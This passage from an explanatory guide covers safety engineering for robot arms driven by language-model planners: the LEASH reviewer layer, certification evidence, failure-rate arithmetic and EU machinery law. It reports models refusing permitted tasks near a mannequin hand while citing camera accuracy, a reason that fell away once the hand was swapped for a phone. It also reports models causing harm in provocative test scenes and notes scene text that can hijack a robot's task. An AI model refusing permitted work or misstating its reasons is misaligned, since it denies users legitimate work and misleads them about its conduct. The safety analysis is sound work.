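Without an added safety layer, the six models that Zhu and colleagues tested caused harm in 9 percent (Gemini 4 Argon in simulation) to 77 percent (Grok 4.7 on the physical arm) of runs. Human reviewers made the final decision on what counted as harm, which included situations where nothing broke, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke such behaviour, so the rates do not predict accidents in ordinary work.

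LEASH gives the planner and its reviewing models a shared written policy of 13 rules, such as keeping electrical devices out of liquids and not releasing an object into a space that someone occupies. None of the rules contains a distance, speed or force. Before the robot acts, a reviewing model gives the proposed action a safety score between 0 and 1, and ordinary code blocks the action if the score is too low. The planner cannot bypass a rejection, but the decision still depends on a model's judgment of a camera image.

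| Planner | Harm in simulation, without LEASH | Harm in simulation, with LEASH | Harm on the physical arm, without LEASH | Harm on the physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
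| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The simulation results, with 276 runs for each planner and condition, are much stronger evidence than the physical ones, since 13 runs without harm are too few to establish a low rate of harm. LEASH added less than 2 percent to task time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. But a single review takes 1.5 to 2 s, long enough for a worker to walk about 3 m, and during a long motion the reviewers check only gripper opening and pouring. So although they can catch a bad plan, the scanner is still needed to detect a person who approaches after the robot has started to move.

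### What the written policy contributed

The planners without LEASH had neither the policy nor the reviewers, so the table cannot show which of the two reduced the harm. Testing them separately would have taken thousands of additional runs, so Zhu and colleagues examined the logs instead. With Jev, the default reviewing model, the check on the task itself stopped only about half of the unsafe requests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused all the others, and the researchers conclude that the planner, guided by the policy, provides most of the protection.

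That is plausible, but the logs are not enough to tell whether it is true. GPT-6 Astra already handled 88.5 percent of the unsafe requests correctly without LEASH, and the reviewer may have stopped exactly the unsafe requests that the planner would otherwise have carried out. Running the same tasks with the policy alone would answer the question. An integrator could do this on a few dozen tasks from their own cell before paying for a reviewer.

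The policy did not work equally well for every planner. Gemini 4 Argon appeared not to follow it in some simulated runs, and 13 of its unsafe actions also passed the reviewer. Its harm rate for hazards that appeared halfway through a task was 17.8 percent without LEASH and 20.0 percent with it. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 often failed to follow instructions at all. Part of the harm they caused came from unstable motion, such as striking the tabletop or a camera. Speed and force limits in the controller address that problem better than more written instructions.

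LEASH also made some tasks harder to finish. On tasks that required memory, GPT-6 Astra's rate of safe success fell from 66.7 to 48.9 percent. Its overall rate still rose from 79.0 to 80.8 percent, partly because correctly refusing an unsafe request counts as a success.

### Refusing to work near people

The opposite problem appeared in two physical tasks, moving a cleaver around a mannequin's hand and placing a small knife close to the hand. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all declined both tasks without moving the arm when LEASH was not in use. Grok 4.7 went ahead and caused harm in both. In similar simulated scenes, GPT-6 Astra had safely completed 16 of 18 runs with the blade near an arm and 14 of 18 handovers.

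When Zhu and colleagues asked the models why they had declined, the answers cited camera accuracy and calibration errors. But they started at once when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip and left the cameras and calibration unchanged. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious when a person is present. LEASH did not solve this, even though its instructions tell the planner to aim for safe completion and avoid unnecessary refusals. The planner lifted the arm in a few runs, but no run completed the task.

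Refusing to move a cleaver past someone's hand is defensible, and a good integrator would design that task out of the cell. But the example cell exists so that a worker and an arm can share a bench, and if the planner also refuses to hand over a housing, the cell fails at that purpose, however safe it is. A planner can't tell from a camera image that the arm has a certified force limit and a scanner, so the integrator could describe these safeguards in the prompt. Nobody has tested whether this reduces unnecessary refusals, and it might also make the planner less careful about hazards they don't cover.

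### Dividing the hazards among the layers

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for an action model, recommends a similar division of work. A reasoning model should handle semantic safety, low-level controllers should handle collision avoidance, balance and force, and each robot should have safety mechanisms specific to its hardware. For the example cell, the division could look like this:

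| Hazard | Layer that should catch it | What that layer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The arm moves too fast | Safety-rated speed limit in the robot's controller | A correct setting that the planner cannot change |
| The arm strikes or presses on a person | Safety-rated force and speed limits | Contact measurements with the actual tool and workpiece |
| A person walks toward the moving arm | Safety-rated scanner and stop | Fields large enough for the arm's speed, load and stopping time |
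| The gripper closes on a finger | Gripper design, or a separate safeguard | The integrator's risk assessment, because the arm's own limits do not cover the gripper |
| The arm hits a fixture or a stack of parts | Barrier filter, with the force limit as a backup | An accurate position and shape for the obstacle |
| The part is too heavy | A program that checks a parts list or a scale | Correct weights |
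| The part is hot or sharp | Choice of part and tool, or a guard | Someone identifying the hazard before the cell starts work |
| The arm carries liquid over electrical equipment | Planner with a written policy, plus a reviewing model | Recognition of the objects and obedience to the policy, neither of which is certain |
| Text in the scene changes the robot's task | Planner and reviewing model for the task, safety-rated limits for the motion | The models for the choice of task; the motion limits hold in any case |

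## Assembling evidence that a certifier could accept

After the integrator of the example cell has assigned each hazard to a layer, someone else has to check that the layers work. This assessor may be a colleague, a testing organisation such as TÜV Rheinland or, for some products sold in the European Union, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity). Any of them will want much the same evidence for each safety function, and a prompted model can supply only part of it.

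### Seven things an assessor asks for

One safety function in the example cell stops the arm when a person comes too close. The integrator could build it from a scanner and a safety controller, or write the 1.09 m limit into the planner's prompt and rely on the planner to send the stop command.

| Evidence | Scanner and safety controller | Planner with a written limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Trigger, reaction, response time and required performance level | Trigger and reaction only |
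| Architecture | Two channels, so that one fault does not disable the stop | Usually one camera, one model and one network connection |
| Dangerous failure rate | A calculation from component data | No accepted method |
| Fault detection | Self-tests that find a dirty window or a stuck output | A timer that finds a missing answer but not a wrong one |
| Controlled software development | Requirements that the manufacturer has traced to code and tests | Control over the prompt but not over the model's training |
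| Validation | Tests against the specification, including deliberate faults | Tests on a small share of the possible scenes |
| Control of changes | Locked parameters with a version number | Possible if the model version stays fixed |

The written limit is a fair start on a specification, but it doesn't define what counts as a person at 1.09 m in a camera image full of shadows, pallets and half-hidden workers. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the main problems in verifying AI, along with limited test coverage and drift over time. A light curtain's programmers work from a specification, but a model is fitted to data and may well get an important case wrong if the data leave it out.

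Fault detection is difficult for a similar reason. Detecting that the planner has wrongly reported an empty bench requires a second source of information about the bench. If that source is reliable enough to override the planner, the integrator can connect it to the stop without going through the planner.

### Three million hours

ISO 13849-1 defines performance level d as a rate of dangerous failures between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A dangerous failure is one that would keep the stop from working when someone needs it.

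Engineers normally use calculation to show that a design falls within this band. Suppose a switch that cuts the motor power fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. That is 1/(30 × 8,760) per hour, or about 3.8 dangerous failures per million hours, which is too many for level d. If the integrator adds a second switch and a circuit that checks both, dangerous failures become much rarer, because the stop then fails only if the second switch sticks before the circuit detects a fault in the first, or if a single cause disables both.

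Nobody has component data of this kind for a planner, so the integrator would have to rely on testing. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 percent confidence that λ is below one in a million per hour, that chance must be no more than 5 percent when λ is exactly one in a million:

T = −ln(0.05)/10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours

A single cell would have to run day and night for about 342 years, or three million hours, without a dangerous failure. One failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. Developers replace planners much sooner than that. Google DeepMind's ER 2, for example, followed ER 1.6 after about three months. Collecting three million hours on one version in that time would require nearly 1,400 cells running around the clock.

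Published robot tests are far smaller. If n independent runs cause no harm, the 95 percent upper bound p on the rate of harm satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 13 physical runs with the LEASH safety layer, so the upper bound is about 21 percent per run. Its 276 simulated runs also caused no harm, which would put the bound at about 1.1 percent if the runs were independent. They probably were not, because 276 is three times the benchmark's 92 tasks, and repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. Counting each task once gives a bound of about 3.2 percent.

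If the example cell handles 500 parts in an eight-hour shift, one dangerous failure per million hours is one per 62.5 million parts handled. Showing this by testing would take about 187 million runs without a failure.

A high score can also hide a high failure rate. A planner that stopped the arm for 99.9 percent of the people who approached would score very well on a benchmark, but with 200 approaches per eight-hour shift, it would fail to stop for someone every 40 hours on average. That rate is 25,000 times the highest that level d allows.

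### Errors that depend on the scene

The comparison with level d is imperfect because that level's failure band concerns random hardware failures, while a model's errors are mostly systematic. ISO/IEC use the established definition of a systematic failure as one that follows from a particular cause and that only a change to the design, the process or something similar can remove.

The planner's failure rate depends on the site as well as the model, so evidence from one site may be of little use at another. A planner that fails to recognise people who kneel could run for three million hours without failing in a factory where nobody kneels, but it might fail every morning in one where a mechanic kneels beside the arm at the start of each day.

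Conventional software has systematic faults too, but assessors judge a safety controller by how its programmer specified, reviewed and tested the code, and they don't expect three million hours of testing. ISO/IEC note that engineers know a great deal about avoiding systematic failures in conventional software, but that learned models are usually developed differently. The three million hours are best understood as the amount of testing needed to replace the missing evidence about development, and even that much testing would cover only the kinds of scene that occurred in it.

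The benchmark bounds also err in the other direction, since 1.1 percent per deliberately hard scene would overstate the rate in ordinary work.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The 2024 document from ISO/IEC, TR 5469, covers three uses of AI, all of which occur in designs for the example cell:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a planner that decides when to stop the arm.
- Conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, such as the scanner and the safety controller.
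- AI as a tool for designing safety functions, such as a language model that turns a clause into a checkable rule.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements that an integrator could claim to meet. According to the report, the mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report also says that engineers can show compliance when they understand the science that links a model's inputs to its outputs. Showing compliance is hard when no such theory exists, as with a planner that interprets camera images.

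For technology that cannot meet the existing standards directly, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, building a model from it and producing outputs. Developers derive acceptance criteria for each stage. An integrator who rents access to a planner can observe only the outputs, so the model's developer would have to supply the evidence about data and training.

A forthcoming technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will provide requirements, guidance and examples, in three parts, for the same three uses of AI. According to BSI, the British standards body, experts in AI and in functional safety are writing it together. DIN, the German standards body, describes the first part in *Artificial intelligence* as a document to use with the applicable functional safety standards, so it will not replace ISO 13849-1.

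ISO lists all three parts at stage 30.60, which means the comment period on the committee drafts has closed. It closed for the third part on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A committee draft can still change considerably, and an integrator who follows one now cannot claim conformity with a published specification.

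Humanoids need further rules because cutting the power, which stops an arm on a bench, can make a humanoid fall on someone. *ARC* lists a draft standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. The example arm is bolted down, so it can rely on ISO 10218 and an ordinary protective stop.

### European law from January 2027

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is binding law, unlike the ISO standards, and a factory that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer. Several of its requirements affect written limits:

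- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.
- Losing the network connection must not create a hazard.
- The machine must identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.
- Version records for safety software must cover five years after each upload.
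- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for a year.

The first two requirements would be hard to meet with a separation limit that exists only in a prompt. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change 1.09 m to 0.5 m, and a planner on a remote server cannot send a stop command while the connection is down. Both requirements are much easier to meet if the limit is set in a password-protected safety controller.

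Manufacturers can assess most kinds of machinery themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that require third-party assessment. One is safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It is unclear whether this category includes a planner with fixed weights, whose behaviour varies with the prompt but does not evolve by itself. Integrators can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the planner out of the safety functions.

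The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will affect machinery later and less directly than originally planned. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex where the requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's own high-risk duties for AI in products by a year, to the same date.

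The Omnibus clarifies when AI counts as a safety component, which is one condition for treating it as high-risk. AI used only for purposes such as automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If the scanner and the safety controller stop the arm regardless of the planner's commands, the planner in the example cell only automates work. But if a wrong decision by the planner could send coolant over a live power strip, and nothing else would prevent an injury, the planner could count as a safety component even if the integrator describes it as a convenience.

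Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* raises concerns about moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach, because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards used to do. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the duties and expects the effect to depend on what the Commission writes. Manufacturers still have a basic duty under the Machinery Regulation to ensure that errors in control logic create no hazards, but until 2028 they lack AI-specific requirements that spell out what evidence to provide.

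The AI Act requires suppliers of models for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. However, the European Union did not include the article with this requirement among those the Commission has to carry over. An integrator who wants advance notice of model updates may therefore have to negotiate it.

### Inside or outside the safety function

One of the two main positions on certifying robots that use learned models is to keep the model outside every safety function and certify only the layer around it. Integrators can do this with existing scanners and controllers, and they can replace the planner without recalculating the failure rate of the stop. Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical use of ER 2 fits this position.

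A safety layer around the model does not cover semantic hazards, and its scanner may stop the arm for a worker who is walking away. Some robots cannot use this approach. For example, a humanoid that needs learned software to stay upright cannot reach a safe state by ignoring that software.

The second position is to develop methods that could qualify learned components for safety functions. BSI justifies TS 22440 partly on the grounds that a lack of suitable requirements makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. TR 5469 describes possible methods, including supervision that keeps a model's behaviour within fixed constraints, combinations of different models, and statistical evaluation. Qualified components would allow shorter separation distances and protection against semantic hazards.

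These methods are much closer to working for a narrow component than for a planner. Engineers can specify and test the task of a person detector with fixed weights, one camera type and a yes-or-no output. A planner accepts any sentence and any picture, and its output may change when someone rewrites its prompt. For action models, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* still lists certified robustness of robot movements and standardised evaluation as open problems.

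For a bolted arm, the first position is right for now, and it does not rule out the second. If a manufacturer releases a certified person detector that uses machine learning, the integrator can replace the scanner with it and still treat the planner as untrusted.

### ARC and permission for one site

The governance proposal *ARC*, which the company Wybe Labs published in September 2026, has three layers:

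1. A laboratory tests the exact model version on Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark.
2. An independent body scores the whole robot on eight abilities, such as correcting its own errors and recognising when it should not act. This scheme is called CRAB.
3. The site operator and a named responsible person authorise one robot for one type of task at one site. This scheme is called LEA.

In the worked example, a robot delivers meals in a care home. It can start under supervision if its model violates fewer than 15 percent of the constraints in the relevant tests. To operate with more autonomy, it needs at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved near miss or injury. It must also follow a fixed fallback sequence in at least 98 percent of exceptions: secure any object, announce the problem, withdraw, notify someone and wait.

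A near miss automatically suspends the permission, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it. Robots that learn on site have a lower maximum level of autonomy than robots with fixed models, because their behaviour may drift from what the assessors tested.

The numbers are the weakest part, and Wybe Labs acknowledges that nobody has validated them. A model that just met the 15 percent threshold would still break a limit in about one of every seven test cases. The 400 hours are also too few to show that a robot meets the permitted rate of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. A robot with no interventions in that time could still have a true rate as high as 0.75 per 100 hours, at 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating the permitted rate would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention.

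The scoring method is unfinished too. The care-home robot scores 720 for generalisation, below the minimum of 750, but *ARC* does not explain how an evaluator would arrive at such a score. A summary table rates model safety as only partly verifiable with the first two layers and fully verifiable with all three, although the third layer is a form of permission and adds no test of the model. Wybe Labs created CRAB and LEA, so it is recommending its own schemes. No regulator recognises either.

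An integrator can still borrow the better ideas for the example cell: testing the exact version of the planner, tying its permission to one site, and suspending that permission after a near miss. These measures do not replace a performance level for the stop.

### An evidence file for the example cell

The file below assumes that the planner chooses parts and calls the action model, while the scanner and safety controller protect people. It also assumes the example cell's usual 2 kg payload.

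| Document | Contents for the example cell |
|---|---|
| Description of use | One arm at up to 1.0 m/s, parts up to 2 kg, trained adults, and a list of permitted tasks |
| Risk assessment | Each hazard and its safeguard, with no injury hazard that depends on the planner alone |
| Safety function specifications | Stop when a person enters the scanner field; speed limit; force limit; no restart until a deliberate reset |
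| Failure-rate calculation | Every device from the scanner to the motor supply |
| Stopping tests | At most 0.3 s and 0.15 m from full speed, with the heaviest permitted part |
| Separation calculation | 1.09 m, with each term traced to Annex L |
| Contact measurements | Force and pressure with the actual gripper and parts, including a hand against the bench at 0.15 m/s |
| Validation report | Results of normal tests and deliberate faults |
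| Planner record | Model version, prompt, tool descriptions, reasoning setting and test results |
| Handbook and change log | Instructions for users, and every change to software or settings |

The failure-rate calculation is short if the manufacturers supply their data. Suppose the dangerous failure rates per hour are 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for the scanner, 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the safety controller and 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ for the arm's stop function. The total is 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the band for level d. Each device must also reach level d itself and have an architecture that allows that level.

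For validation, the integrator should test how the arm responds to unsafe commands from the models. With nobody in the cell, a short program replaces the planner and the action model. It requests 2 m/s, drives the arm toward a dummy, tries to restart the arm while the dummy is still in the scanner field, and tries to change the speed limit. The arm should keep to every limit. The integrator also unplugs the network and disconnects one scanner channel to confirm that the arm stays safe. Because these tests do not involve the models, their results remain valid when the models change.

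The risk assessment must address semantic hazards before the cell starts work. For the coolant, the integrator could require closed containers and move the power strip away from the bench. The planner's written policy can remain as an extra precaution, but the assessor should not count it as risk reduction.

The planner record therefore supports the modest claim that the planner usually does the permitted work correctly and rarely triggers the safeguards. About 300 varied runs without a serious error would give 95 percent confidence that the serious error rate is below 1 percent for similar work. At one minute per run, the testing would take five hours.

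### What to repeat after a change

How much of the file a change affects depends on what it alters physically:

| Change | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the prompt, same tasks | Planner tests | Everything on the safety functions |
| New task or object in the prompt | Risk assessment and planner tests; contact measurements if the part or the arm's poses are new | Failure-rate calculation |
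| New planner version | All planner tests, and a check of which tools it can call | Everything on the safety functions |
| New action model | Tests of both models together; contact measurements for any new poses | Failure-rate calculation; scanner fields, if speed and load limits stay the same |
| Heavier part or different gripper | Risk assessment, stopping tests, separation distance, scanner fields and contact measurements | Failure-rate calculation, if the safety devices stay the same |
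| New scanner position or safety setting | Separation calculation and validation of the affected functions | Most planner tests |

Results from an old planner version do not count toward the 300 runs for a new one, even if the provider describes the update as minor. The provider of a hosted model might also update it without changing its name. The integrator should choose a fixed version where the provider offers one and regularly repeat a small set of tests to detect unannounced changes. If the results shift, the integrator should stop using the planner until the full set has been run again.

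The European Union's Machinery Regulation has its own threshold, called a substantial modification. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. Rewording the prompt for the same tasks should stay below this threshold. The integrator can make later decisions easier by listing in the file which prompt changes the original risk assessment already covers.

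A prompt edit can also invalidate physical evidence without anyone noticing. If a production manager adds a 10 kg casting to the planner's list of parts, the required separation distance rises to 1.30 m, and the unchanged scanner field is then 0.21 m too small. To prevent this, a program outside the planner should reject any part above 2 kg until the integrator has repeated the stopping tests and enlarged the field.
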